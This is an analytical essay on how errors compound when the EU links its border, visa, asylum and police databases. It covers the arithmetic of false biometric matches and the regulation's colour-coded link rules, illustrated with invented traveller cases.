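# How errors compound when separately built identification systems are linked

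## Identification systems and the European project to link them

An identification system is a database, along with the staff and machines that feed and search it, that lets an authority find out who someone is or check that people are who they claim to be. Governments built most of these systems separately, each for one job, such as issuing visas or catching wanted people. The European Union is now linking six of them. They hold records on travellers, visa applicants, asylum seekers, people with criminal convictions and people the police are looking for, and the great majority of those recorded are not EU citizens. Once the databases are linked, an officer can search them all at once, and software can flag when one person seems to appear in several. A mistake in one database can also have wider effects.

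An invented case shows the change. Samia and Rim apply for visas at the same consulate on the same morning. The clerk scans Samia's fingers while Rim's application is open, then scans Rim's into Samia's, so each woman's file holds the other's fingerprints. Two months later Samia lands in Europe, and a border guard finds that her fingerprints don't match her visa file. The guard looks at her passport photograph, decides the scanner is faulty and lets her in. While the visa database stands alone, the worst likely result is a delay or perhaps a refused entry, and a single consulate can correct the error.

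Suppose the visa database is linked to the others, and Rim overstays her visa. The country she stayed in enters an alert in the shared police database, telling officers to act when they find her. Officials there attach the fingerprints from her visa file, which are actually Samia's. When a police officer in another country stops Samia and scans her fingers, the search returns Rim's name and alert. If Samia applies for asylum under her own name, software that compares the databases finds the same fingerprints under two names, as it would in a case of identity fraud.

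Every fingerprint comparison was correct, including the one the border guard ignored. Samia's fingerprints do match those in Rim's file, so even a perfect matching system would have given the same result. The mistake now involves the consulate that swapped the prints, the country that entered the alert, the police force that acted on it and the asylum office that received the fraud warning. Samia has to work out which of them to write to, and she has no particular reason to think of the consulate.

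### Matches and links

Identification means searching many records to find out who a person is. The police officer who scans Samia's fingers without a name to check runs this kind of one-to-many search. Verification means checking a claimed identity against one record, a one-to-one comparison, as the border guard did.

Either kind of check can produce a false match, which treats two different people as the same, or a missed match, which fails to recognise the same person. The consequences depend on the task. In a visa check at the border, a missed match delays an honest traveller and a false match lets an impostor through. In a search of a police list, a false match puts the wrong person under suspicion and a missed match lets the wanted person go. A verification has one opportunity for a false match, while an identification has one for every record searched, so the same matcher at the same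 setting will produce more false matches as the database grows.

A link is a stored statement about how records in different systems relate, for example that they describe one person. Rim's visa record is a consulate's statement that an applicant gave this name, this passport and these fingerprints. Samia's asylum record is a similar statement by an asylum office. Neither office has stated that the two records belong to the same woman. Whoever makes the link adds that claim, and it can be false even if both offices made no mistakes, such as when two men share a common name and a date of birth. It can also be false when the comparison behind it was correct, as with Samia. Both are false links, which wrongly treat the records of different people as one person's. An inspector could check every field in both databases, find almost no errors, and still know very little about whether the links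 between them are true.

### The six databases

The EU's six systems were built in different decades and for different policies. The Schengen Information System (SIS) dates from 1995, according to *Outlook 2026* from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs all six. Eurodac followed in January 2003, originally to determine which country had to examine an asylum claim (European Policy Centre, 2025). The Visa Information System (VIS) dates from 2011 and the Entry/Exit System (EES) from October 2025. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) and the criminal-records index for non-EU nationals (ECRIS-TCN) are the newest.

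| System | Purpose | People covered | Who enters the data | Biometrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | Alerts on people and objects | Wanted and missing people; non-EU nationals with no right to stay | National police, border, immigration and judicial authorities | Fingerprints, palm prints, photographs; DNA for some missing people |
| VIS | Handling short-stay visas | Visa applicants | Consulates and other visa authorities | Fingerprints and photographs |
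| Eurodac | Managing asylum claims and irregular migration | Asylum seekers; people who crossed the border irregularly; since June 2026 also overstayers and resettled people | National asylum, border and immigration authorities | Fingerprints; facial images since June 2026 |
| EES | Recording entries, exits and refusals in place of passport stamps | Non-EU nationals on short stays | Border guards | Fingerprints and facial images |
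| ETIAS | Screening before travel | Visitors who need no visa | The travellers themselves, online | None |
| ECRIS-TCN | Showing which country holds a person's criminal record | Non-EU nationals and stateless people convicted in the EU | Criminal-records authorities of the convicting country | Fingerprints; facial images in some cases |

A consular clerk, a border guard with a queue and a tourist typing on a phone make different kinds of mistakes when they enter data, and each database has its own conventions for spelling names and recording uncertain birth dates. ETIAS relies on information that applicants enter themselves. According to Statewatch's *Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* (2026), software will check each application against several databases, and a national office must review any hit by hand.

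By mid-April 2026 the EES alone had registered more than 52 million entries and exits, according to eu-LISA's *Carriers Working Group of 14 April 2026* (2026). *Roadmap for interoperability* (2026) reports that the system keeps travellers' data for three years.

### Why the EU wanted the links

The official case for linking these databases dates from April 2016, when the European Commission proposed changing how they fitted together. The databases were developed separately, so border guards, police officers and judges might have trouble connecting information held in different systems, according to the Commission's *Interoperability* (2026). An expert group concluded in May 2017 that linking was necessary and technically feasible. On 20 May 2019 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted two regulations to link the databases. They needed two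 because some countries take part in only some of the databases. Every EU member except Ireland joined the scheme, as did Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/818* (2019) gives the practical reasons for linking the databases. The same person may be recorded in different databases under different or incomplete identities, which helps anyone trying to use more than one identity. Police sometimes stop people who have no papers, have doubtful ones or will not cooperate, and after a disaster they may need to identify human remains. Investigators of terrorism and serious crime do not know in advance which databases, if any, hold information on a suspect, and the legislators said this caused delays.

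In the preamble, the legislators also accepted that the identity data in any single system may be incorrect, and they wanted authorities to be able to check it against the other systems. This argument has merit, because in a stand-alone visa database Samia's swapped fingerprints could go unnoticed until the file expired. Linked databases would reveal the contradiction as soon as she applied for asylum. Whether that helps her depends on whether the official reviewing it suspects her or suspects a clerical error and calls the consulate.

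The same preamble is weaker on biometrics. The legislators reasoned that fingerprints and facial images are "unique and therefore much more reliable than alphanumeric data", meaning names, dates and document numbers. They probably are more reliable for most purposes, but uniqueness alone doesn't establish that. The system compares scans of fingers, which may be smudged or partial, and relies on somebody having filed each scan under the right name.

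### Four components

The European search portal lets an officer enter a name or a fingerprint once to search every EU database the officer may consult, as well as the data of Europol and Interpol, the European and international police organisations. According to eu-LISA, the portal keeps none of the personal data it retrieves.

The shared biometric matching service converts fingerprints and facial images into templates, which are mathematical summaries of their features, and compares templates from different databases. It labels each template with its database of origin. It excludes palm prints and DNA, which only SIS holds.

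The common identity repository stores names, travel-document details and biometric data for everyone registered in any of the systems except SIS, which keeps its own. The 2019 regulations move this data out of the separate databases and into the repository, where each person is supposed to have one individual file. Police may search it to identify someone without credible papers, and the officer sees the identity and document data with no indication of which database they came from. This is serious for Samia because nothing on the officer's screen would point to a visa file.

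The multiple-identity detector compares new or changed records with those in the repository and in SIS, and stores its findings as links. Each link has a colour that shows its status, and an official must settle the doubtful ones, which are yellow. Later officers can see these stored findings, whereas an officer who draws a conclusion from a portal search may forget it.

### What is running in December 2026

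The timetable has slipped several times. The Council of the EU (2023) planned to have the portal and the repository running in the first half of 2025 and to finish with the detector in the second half of 2026. The shared matching service started on 19 May 2025, as EIG Law's *EU Commission Announces Shared Biometric Matching Service* reported. The EES began in October 2025 and reached every external border of the Schengen area, the European zone without internal border checks, on 10 April 2026.

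The portal and the repository both started on 12 June 2026. The European Commission had set that date two weeks earlier, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1155* (2026) for the portal and *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1156* (2026) for the repository. A rebuilt Eurodac went live with them and malfunctioned during an update that day, according to Reuters' *EU asylum database malfunctions on migration pact launch day* (2026).

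SIS, VIS, Eurodac, the EES and three of the four linking components are running, but ETIAS is not. In April the Commission still expected ETIAS to launch in the last quarter of 2026. By August it had no launch date, as Euronews reported in *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026), and Corry (2026) reported in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* that it still had none in mid-October. The official website says there will be several months' notice before any launch, according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*. eu-LISA planned to start ECRIS-TCN during 2026, but on 30 June the Commission still counted it among the systems to come.

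The detector has not started either. According to eu-LISA (2026), its management board met a few days after the June launch and welcomed the new components, which were the portal, the repository and the matching service and did not include the detector. The Council of the EU (2025) had already moved the detector into the plans for the years after 2026.

The working components are not yet connected to every system. eu-LISA's *New Eurodac enters operation* announced that the rebuilt Eurodac is fully integrated with the repository. For SIS and VIS, the agency's plan for 2026 was only to finish designing and begin building their connections to the components.

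eu-LISA gives 2027 as the year in which the whole framework should reach full operation. That looks optimistic. On 5 March 2026 the member states' interior and justice ministers approved a revised schedule for the new VIS, the version that will run automatic queries against the other databases. It puts short-stay visas in the last quarter of 2028 and long-stay visas and residence permits in the third quarter of 2029. Perhaps the agency means that the components themselves will all exist by 2027. Full linking of all six databases can hardly come before VIS is ready for it.

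Because of the delay, the detector has not yet produced any links that could be checked for errors. In comments included in the Council of the EU's *Non-paper on the Implementation of Interoperability* (2025), Romania's delegation wrote that nobody could yet estimate how many yellow links border checks would generate. Norway explained that a unit at Frontex, the EU border agency, would resolve the yellow links during a first transitional year and was recruiting staff for the work. The Czech delegation, commenting on a proposal to keep Frontex involved after that year, asked who would be responsible if Frontex got a biometric check wrong and the person disputed it.

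The underlying technology has also had little independent testing. The EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security has published a policy brief, announced in eu-LISA's *News and events*, that calls for stronger independent evaluation of biometric systems in the EU. Until the detector has run for some time and someone has checked a sample of its links, evidence about its errors has to come from the parts it depends on, the rules its operators must follow, and linked systems elsewhere whose errors people have already counted.

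## The mathematics of joining error-prone databases

A short calculation gives the expected number of false links for any matcher before it runs. The calculation uses the sizes of the two databases, the number of people who appear in both, and the matcher's rates of false and missed matches.

### Counting false links

Suppose database A holds 1 million records and database B holds 5 million. To find everyone who is in both, software compares every record in A with every record in B, which makes 5 trillion comparisons. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that wrongly end in a match. So the expected number of false links is:

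false links = size of A × size of B × false match rate

At one false match per billion comparisons, five trillion comparisons produce an average of 5,000 false matches. This average is the same whether or not the errors are correlated, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Correlation affects which people are falsely linked and how far the actual count may stray from 5,000.

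Whether 5,000 is a lot depends on the number of true links. Suppose 100,000 people are in both databases and the matcher finds 95% of them, which gives 95,000 true links. Then:

share of links that are wrong = false links ÷ (false links + true links found)

Of the 100,000 links, 5,000, or 5%, are wrong, even though the matcher errs only once in a billion comparisons.

Now suppose only 10,000 people are in both databases. The same matcher still makes 5,000 false links but finds only 9,500 true ones, so about 34% of the links are wrong. A laboratory test of the matcher would give identical results for both projects.

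Names and birth dates distinguish people less well than fingerprints do. If a weak name search makes one false match per 10 million comparisons (an illustrative figure), it produces 500,000 false links, and about 84% of all links are wrong.

| False match rate | People in both | False links | True links found | Share of links that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per billion | 100,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5% |
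| 1 per billion | 10,000 | 5,000 | 9,500 | 34% |
| 1 per 10 million | 100,000 | 500,000 | 95,000 | 84% |
| 1 per 10 million | 10,000 | 500,000 | 9,500 | 98% |

To bring the share down to 1% with 100,000 people in both databases, the matcher could make at most about one false match per 5 billion comparisons. That limit is for a single pair of databases. Five of the six EU systems hold biometrics, which makes ten pairs.

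The same multiplication applies to a single search. If a person is not in a database of N records, the chance that a search wrongly returns somebody is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate. For small rates this is very close to N × f. Grother (2026), who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example in *Face Recognition* of a casino that checks its visitors against photographs of 500 known cheats. At one false match per million comparisons and 10,000 visitors a day, the casino should expect five false alarms daily. He adds that some search algorithms produce roughly the same rate of false alarms however large the database grows. For those, the multiplication overstates the problem.

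Searching database B for someone who isn't in it gives a false hit 0.5% of the time. If the police search it for 1,000 people, only one of whom is in it, they should expect about five false hits and one true one. The National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010) explains that error rates alone don't determine how often a match is right, because that also depends on how many of the people searched for are in the database. Adding people the system will never encounter should lower confidence in each match, and the council therefore urged extreme care over "interoperability" between databases. It cites the arrest of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whom the FBI wrongly connected to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. The US Justice Department's inspector general concluded that a database as large as the one searched can turn up a confusingly similar print from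 the wrong person.

### The biometric birthday problem

False matches also occur inside a single database. In a room of 23 people, two of them probably share a birthday, which surprises most people because they think of the 23 people and forget the 253 pairs. A database of N people contains N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, and each pair is a chance for a false match. The computer scientist John Daugman carried this over to biometrics, and Durbet and Lafourcade (2024), in *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security*, give a proof of his formula:

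chance of at least one false match ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^(N(N − 1) ÷ 2)

The formula assumes that false matches between different pairs are independent. The chance of at least one false match reaches one half when the number of people, N, is about 1.18 divided by the square root of the false match rate, f. Durbet and Lafourcade take one false match per million as typical of current systems and write that such a system can hold about a hundred people before a false match becomes more likely than not, but their formula gives about 1,180. At one per billion it gives about 37,000, far fewer people than any national or European database holds. They calculate that a database of a billion people would need a rate of around one in a billion billion.

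In the worked example, database A already contains about 500 pairs of different people whom the matcher would confuse, and database B contains about 12,500. Comparing A with B adds the 5,000 pairs from the first calculation. The total is 18,000, which matches the birthday formula's pair count for a single database of 6 million records. B alone therefore had more potential confusions than the join adds, but they do no harm until someone searches B or checks it for duplicates, and joining databases usually involves both.

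If A, B and the number of people in both all double, true links double but false links quadruple, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the size. A matcher that was good enough for a pilot project can therefore be too weak for the full system. At this scale, the share of links that are wrong is a more useful measure than the birthday formula, because at least one false match is practically certain in any large database.

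### What recent tests have measured

The assumed rate of one false match per billion is realistic for fingerprints. In NIST's *Friction Ridge Image and Features (FRIF) Technology Evaluation (TE)* (18 June 2026), software from the Japanese company NEC searched a database of 3 million people using all ten fingers. NIST set the threshold so that 0.1% of searches for people who were not in the database wrongly returned somebody. At that setting, the software missed 0.01% of the people who were in it. Dividing 0.1% by 3 million gives roughly one false match per 3 billion comparisons, if the multiplication rule holds for this software.

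Fewer fingers gave worse results. The software missed 0.3% with only the four fingers of the left hand and 0.17% with only the right hand. It missed 0.04% with two index fingers against 1.6 million people.

Other companies did about as well. The French company Idemia had a miss rate of 0.03% with two index fingers and said this was five to ten times better than in 2012, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*. By March 2026 the German company Dermalog was one of two participants with no misses in the ten-finger test, as Biometric Update reported in *0% false negative for Dermalog in NIST FRIF identification flats evaluation*. The difference between zero and 0.01% means little here, because only about 10,000 of the test's 30,000 searches were for people in the database, so 0.01% is a single miss.

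At one false match per 3 billion comparisons, the worked example would produce about 1,700 false links, or 1.7% of all links. If only 10,000 people were in both databases, 15% of links would be wrong. I would not expect a working system to do as well as NIST's test. NIST used the same image sets as in 2012, and each person searched for had either one correct record or none. The example assumes that 95% of the people in both databases are found, which allows for smudged prints and records with no prints.

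Faces are harder for machines to tell apart, although the best algorithms have become very good. Grother thinks a search with a leading recent algorithm will succeed as long as the person is in the database, the stored photograph isn't too old, and the image is of reasonable quality and hasn't been manipulated. The photograph's age matters most for young people. One 2024 algorithm, searching 1.6 million border photographs, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had first been photographed as young teenagers ten years earlier. Face matchers also often can't separate identical twins, although twins have different fingerprints.

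### Differences between groups

A single false match rate is an average, and for faces it hides very large differences between groups. Grother reports results for one algorithm from 2023 at a setting meant to give three false matches per 100,000 comparisons. The rate was about one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65, more than 200 times higher. That setting is too loose for joining databases of millions, since it would yield 150 million false links in the worked example. But differences between groups persist in searches at stricter settings. NIST set each search algorithm's threshold so that about one in 500 searches for Eastern European women gave a false hit. At its threshold, one algorithm gave a false hit in about one in 16 searches for East Asian women.

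Better photographs don't eliminate false matches between similar faces. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that these occur even in pristine images, whereas poor lighting or a badly placed camera mostly causes missed matches. One cause of false matches is training the algorithm on too few faces from a group. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces.

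The number of errors then depends on the make-up of the databases. Grother gives an example with 20,000 people from one group in a database and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is one in 100,000 within the first group and one in 10 million within the second, and nobody matches across groups. If officers search for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the database, they should expect about 200 false hits for the first group and 8 for the second. The first group therefore gets 96% of the false hits, although it makes up a fifth of the database.

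Matchers most often confuse people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, so NIST measures false matches between such people. This matters for the EU's databases, which mostly hold non-EU nationals. A register of asylum seekers and one of visa applicants may both contain many young men from the same few countries. A test on a mixed population would then understate the errors from joining them.

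### Errors along a chain

Linking records usually takes several steps. In Samia's case, a clerk files the fingerprints, a scanner captures them again later, software compares the two sets, an official confirms the link, and another office copies the result into an alert. Suppose each step goes wrong in 2% of cases and a single error spoils the case. If the errors are independent, the share of spoiled cases is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

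If each of five steps makes an error in 2% of cases, the share of cases with at least one error depends on how much the errors overlap. If they always affect the same cases, the share is only 2%. A man with worn fingertips, for example, might scan badly at the consulate and the border, and then give the matcher a poor image too. If no case ever has two errors, the share is 10%. Real systems fall somewhere in between, and finding out where requires following individual cases from the first step to the last, because the separate error rates don't measure overlap.

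So correlated errors affect fewer cases in a chain, but they fall repeatedly on the same people, who face a new error at each office. The calculation also assumes that no later step corrects an earlier mistake. When an official notices and corrects one, the chain does better than 9.6%.

### Why a second check may add little

Correlation has the opposite effect when the second step is there to catch the errors of the first. Suppose two checks each let through 2% of false links. If their errors are independent, both fail together in 0.04% of cases, which is 2% of 2%. In general:

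chance that both fail = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two checks each have a 2% error rate and their errors are independent, both fail in 0.04% of cases. With a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, both fail in about 0.24% of cases, six times as often. With a correlation of 0.5, both fail in about 1% of cases. With perfect correlation, both fail in 2% of cases, so the second check catches none of the errors the first one misses.

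NIST's test of one iris matcher, updated in May 2026, gives some evidence that errors in matching a person's two eyes are not independent. With one eye, the software failed to rank the right person first in 0.83% of searches. If the two eyes failed independently, both would fail in about 0.007% of searches. With both eyes, the software failed in 0.37%, more than 50 times as often. The comparison is rough, because the software combines the two images rather than checking each eye in turn. The likely explanation is that whatever spoils one eye's image, such as a poor camera or a blink, tends to spoil the other's, and a misfiled record makes both fail.

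Adding the second eye still cut misses from 11.3% to 0.6% at a strict setting where 0.1% of searches gave a false hit. False matches may also be correlated. Daugman found a small correlation between the irises of twins, and between a person's own two eyes, with the traditional matching method. He has since reported a much stronger correlation with some newer matchers based on deep learning.

A human reviewer is a weaker second check than it might seem, because face search software gives the reviewer the people it found most similar, so the reviewer sees mainly lookalikes. Of the 5,000 false links in the worked example, 100 would remain if the reviewer wrongly confirmed 2% of them, but 2,500 would remain if lookalikes fooled the reviewer half the time.

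### Chained merging

If software links record A to B and B to C, it may treat all three as one person without comparing A with C. Through this chained merging, one false link can combine two whole sets of records that were each correct.

This happens even with a good matcher. In the worked example at one false match per billion, about 11% of the 5,000 false links (about 560) involve a record that also has a true link, so each would pull at least three records into one group. Both people in such a group appear to have a longer history than they do, and an official who removes the false link has to work out which record belongs to whom.

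At higher error rates, the groups start to join up. A record in A has false links to an average of 5 million × f records in B, and each of those has false links to an average of 1 million × f records in A. The product of these averages is the average number of new A records reached in each round trip. If it is below one, the chain soon ends. If it is above one, each round tends to reach more records than the last, and a large part of both databases can merge into one group.

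The product reaches one when f is 1 ÷ √(5 trillion), or about 4.5 false matches per 10 million comparisons. At that rate, each record in A has on average 2.2 false links and each record in B has 0.45. True links lower the tipping point slightly, to about 4.3 per 10 million. The weak name search in the example produces one per 10 million, well below that. But at one false match per million, the rate that Durbet and Lafourcade call typical, roughly 95% of A and 60% of B would join a single group of about 4 million records.

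In practice, false links are concentrated among people with common names or similar faces, not spread at random as this calculation assumes. Large merges can begin in those groups while the average false-link rate still looks safe. A system can avoid this problem by requiring a direct comparison between every two records before treating them as the same person's, but it will then miss some true links.

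### Accept, reject or ask a person

In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard statistical method for deciding which pairs of records to link. For each piece of information, statisticians calculate how many times more likely two records are to agree if they belong to the same person than if they don't. They multiply these ratios to score the pair.

In the worked example, only one pair in 50 million belongs to the same person, so the odds against a true link start at about 50 million to one. Records of the same person might agree on birth date 95% of the time, allowing for typing errors, and records of different people about once in 25,000. Agreement on birth date is therefore about 24,000 times more likely if the records belong to the same person. Agreement on a common name, shared by one person in 100, multiplies this by 95. The combined factor is about 2.3 million, which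 still leaves odds of roughly 22 to one against a true link. If the name is rare, shared by one person in 100,000, the odds become about 45 to one in favour.

The multiplication assumes that the pieces of information are independent, and they often aren't. Names go in and out of fashion, so people with the same first name are more likely to be the same age. Offices that write 1 January for an unknown birth date create thousands of records with that date. Both make the score look stronger than it is.

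Fellegi and Sunter then use two thresholds. The software accepts pairs that score above the upper threshold and rejects those below the lower one, and a person decides the rest. For any chosen limits on the two kinds of error, their rule makes this middle group as small as possible. The yellow links of the EU's detector are such a group. Face searches produce one too. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images the scores of true and false matches were indistinguishable, so a human had to decide, though algorithms have improved a great deal since then.

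The middle group can be large. Suppose that at the upper threshold, the software makes one false match per 10 billion comparisons and finds 85,000 of the 100,000 people who are in both databases. At the lower threshold, it makes one per 100 million and finds 97,000. The software then links 85,500 pairs automatically, of which 500 are wrong. Reviewers receive 12,000 true pairs and 49,500 false ones, so about four out of five pairs they see are false. At five minutes each, the review takes about 5,100 hours, or a year's work for three people.

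The share of false links now depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If they get 2% of the pairs wrong, about 1.5% of the final links are false. If they get 10% wrong, about 5.4% are false, which is no better than the 5% that the single threshold gave without reviewers. A 10% error rate is plausible for faces. Grother reports that people are far worse than algorithms at comparing strangers, especially when tired, rushed or untrained, although they can be better at ruling out a match and at telling twins apart. The National Research Council warned that frequent false alarms make staff careless.

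Romania's delegation found that an estimate of yellow links was missing. Producing one would require the false match rate at the lower threshold, which determines most of the workload. Lowering that threshold tenfold would catch a few more true pairs but send reviewers nearly ten times as many false ones.

### When linking removes errors

The formulas so far count only the matcher's mistakes, but misfiled records add others. Suppose 0.1% of the files in database A, or 1,000, hold another person's fingerprints, as Rim's file holds Samia's. About 100 of the people those prints belong to will also be in B, and the matcher will find 95 of them. It will link each one to the wrong person's file in A, even though the fingerprints do match. A better matcher would find all 100 and so make five more wrong links.

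Linking can help here if the databases hold a second biometric that is independent of the first. Samia's fingerprints in a new record match Rim's visa file, but Samia's face matches the photograph in her own file. The contradiction appears only when someone compares both fingerprints and faces with a record made elsewhere.

In the worked example, suppose the software compares the photographs behind every fingerprint match, wrongly accepting one in 1,000 pairs of different faces and wrongly rejecting 1% of true pairs. The check would miss about five of the 5,000 false links and flag nearly all of the 95 misfiled records. It would also wrongly question about 950 true links. Officials would have around 6,000 contradictions to look into, and for the first time they would have a chance of finding the consulate's mistake. The check would catch fewer false links for groups whose faces the software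 confuses more often.

The main technical argument for joining databases with several biometrics is that combining sources lowers both false and missed matches. The World Bank's *Primer on Biometrics for ID Systems* states this and adds that finding duplicates among millions of people often requires combining sources. Linking can also find one person filed under two identities, which is a common fault. When Grother's team searched 12 million police photographs, some of the highest similarity scores between supposedly different people came from photographs of the same person under two identity numbers.

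The benefit depends on the two biometrics having independent errors, both at the enrolment desk and in the software. A face matcher and a fingerprint matcher rarely make the same mistake. But if the clerk had also photographed each woman while the other's application was open, Samia's face and fingerprints would both match Rim's file, making the wrong link look stronger. Only the name and passport would not match, and a reviewer could easily mistake that for identity fraud. As the National Research Council points out, greater confidence in a match does not bring equal confidence in the data attached to it.

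## The written rules for turning a match into a decision

When matching software reports that two records agree, EU law determines whether the software links the records automatically, whether an official must review them, and what later officers see. For borders and visas, these rules are in Chapter V, *Multiple-identity detector*, of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/817* (2019). Regulation 2019/818 extends them to police cooperation, asylum and criminal records. Nobody can compare the rules with practice until the detector runs, but they are detailed enough to show how they would apply to an imaginary traveller.

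### From a new record to a coloured link

The detector starts when somebody creates or updates a record. A border guard opens a file in the EES, a consulate enters a visa application, a traveller applies for an ETIAS authorisation, or a country enters an alert on a person in SIS. The software then runs up to three searches. The shared matching service compares any new fingerprints or facial image with the templates it already holds. The search portal looks for the same names, birth date, sex and nationality, and then for the same travel document. These searches cover only the other databases, so if VIS holds two files on the same man, the detector won't compare them with each other.

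If the searches find nothing, the border check or visa application goes on as usual. If they find a match, the software must create a link. If the matching record already has a link, the software must extend that link to the new record. The regulation doesn't require the new record to match the others in the group as well, so it allows the chained merging described earlier.

White and red links also make the common repository add new data to the linked record's file instead of opening another. A false white link therefore puts two people's data in one file. Each item keeps a tag naming its source database, which should help officials separate the data once they notice the error.

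| Colour | Who sets it | Pattern in the data | What it means | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Software, or an official after a yellow link | Same biometrics and the same or similar identity data; or same travel document and the same or similar identity data, where one database has no biometrics | One person | Authorities with access to both databases |
| Yellow | Software | Same biometrics but different identity data; same identity data but different biometrics; same travel document but different biometrics, or different identity data where one database has no biometrics | Undecided | The authorities that verify links |
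| Green | An official | Same identity data or travel document but different biometrics; or same travel document but different identity data, where one database has no biometrics | Two people | Authorities with access to both databases, if a search brings up both records |
| Red | An official | Any of the yellow patterns | Someone is using several identities, or another person's identity or document, without justification | Any authority with access to at least one of the databases |

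The regulation lists matching biometrics with similar names under both yellow and white links. Another article requires a white link when identity data are similar, so white probably applies. Commission decisions of August 2021 lay down more technical rules for creating links, and the Commission drafted amendments to them in 2025, according to *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Decisions* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU bodies handle personal data. Those rules may settle this conflict and some of the gaps below.

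The authority whose new record triggered the match normally settles a yellow link. This can be border guards, visa officers, the ETIAS units, or the national SIRENE bureau, which handles SIS alerts. If the link involves an alert on someone who is wanted for arrest, missing, sought for a court case or under discreet checks, the SIRENE bureau of the country that entered the alert decides instead, because the legislators thought these alerts too sensitive to share with every authority that might trigger a match.

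The official sees the linked identity data, travel documents and biometrics, and which databases they came from. That is more than a police officer sees when identifying someone through the repository, and it could help Samia, since the official would at least know that a visa file was involved. The official also gets access to the "identity confirmation file", which the detector creates and stores. The file holds the links, the names of the databases, a number for retrieving the records, the responsible authority and the date, but it has no field for the official's reasons.

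At the border, the guard must begin the verification with the traveller present, let her explain, and consider her explanation. The guard should finish within 12 hours of the link's creation "where possible". These duties appear only in the paragraph on the authorities that create EES files. In other cases, the preamble says officials should assess the link in the person's presence where they can. The official then changes the link to white, green or red.

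### When two identities count as the same

How a match becomes a decision depends largely on whether two sets of identity data are "the same or similar". The legislators left that definition to the European Commission, which set it out in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/333* (2023) and, for police cooperation and asylum, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/332* (2023), which has the same rules. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/327* (2026) added Eurodac's fields to the comparison tables.

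Two records have the same identity data if they share at least one surname, at least one first name, the date of birth, the sex and at least one nationality. The names, birth dates and sex must match exactly after the software has put both records into a common format. The surname condition is broad, because surnames at birth, former surnames, aliases and pseudonyms all count.

"Similar" covers small differences caused by clerical errors or different alphabets. Two names are similar if they differ by a known transliteration, a hyphen, a pair of swapped words or letters, or a single character added, dropped or changed. They are also similar if one is truncated or if the surname and first name are in each other's fields. Dates are similar if the day and month are reversed, if one comes from another calendar, or if they differ by one character. Sex must match exactly, so a clerical error in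 that field makes the two identities count as different.

Allowing one changed character is a looser test for a date than for a name. A man born on 12 March 1985 is one digit away from 37 other possible birth dates between 1905 and 1995, including 22 March 1985 and 12 March 1975. Reversing the day and month adds 3 December. Software that accepts all of these treats 39 dates as agreeing instead of one, which makes a chance agreement roughly forty times as likely if birth dates are spread evenly over those years. The rules also don't specify how many small differences are allowed in total. Two records might still count as similar despite one wrong letter in the name, a reversed date and a misspelt birthplace.

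eu-LISA has to turn the rules into an algorithm and report on its effects. The Commission wants to limit the number of yellow links because of the burden on travellers and officials, and it can ask eu-LISA to adjust the algorithm if officials would otherwise have to turn too many of them white. Officials will notice unnecessary yellow links, since they have to clear them, but nobody has to look at an automatic white one. The pressure will therefore be towards more white links. The repository keeps logs of each comparison to monitor accuracy and deletes them after a year at most. A link lasts for as long as the linked records remain in two databases, so it can outlive the log of why the software made it.

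### Three cases

Invented cases can show which mistakes these rules allow, but not how often the mistakes will happen. That depends on the algorithm, the technical rules, the care officials take and the number of travellers in each situation.

Priya Sharma, an Indian citizen with a multiple-entry visa, has visited Europe once. She then marries, becomes Priya Mehta and gets a new passport. If she applies for a new visa, VIS records both her new surname and her surname at birth. Her surname at birth matches the one in her EES file, and her face matches too, so the software creates a white link and nobody stops her.

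Suppose she travels on the old visa instead, carrying both passports. The border guard updates her EES file to Mehta, and the EES has no field for a surname at birth. Her visa file has only Sharma, as both her surname and her surname at birth. Her face still matches but the names don't, so the link is yellow. She shows the guard her marriage certificate, and the guard turns the link white, which means one person with a justified second identity. The rules have worked in this case, although mostly women will face the delay. If the guard doesn't believe her, the link becomes red.

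Two South Korean men named Kim Min-jun have the same birth date but different passports. One is the subject of a refusal-of-entry alert in SIS that includes no fingerprints. The other applies for an ETIAS authorisation, and ETIAS holds no biometrics. The name search finds a match, and because the identity data are the same, Article 28 requires a white link "in accordance with Article 33". But Article 33 allows a white link without biometrics only if the travel document also matches. The regulation has no link colour for two records that share only a name, birth date and nationality.

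The sensible reading is that the software makes no link between the two men. The detector then causes the second man no problem, but ETIAS separately screens applications against SIS, so an official there will still have to tell the men apart. On a literal reading of Article 28, the software would record them as one person without any official seeing the decision. If SIS and another database held fingerprints for the two men, the link would be yellow, and an official could turn it green to show later officers that they are different people.

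The consulate's mistake with Samia and Rim triggers nothing at first, because neither woman is in any other database. Then the authorities enter the alert on Rim, using the fingerprints from her visa file, which are Samia's. Because the alert and the file match on both name and fingerprints, the software makes a white link. Both records are about Rim, but the link makes Samia's fingerprints look like confirmed evidence of Rim's identity.

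The contradiction appears when Samia applies for asylum. The software finds her fingerprints in Rim's visa file and alert, under another name. It also finds her name and passport in her own visa file, with different fingerprints. All of these links are yellow, and an official has to choose new colours for them.

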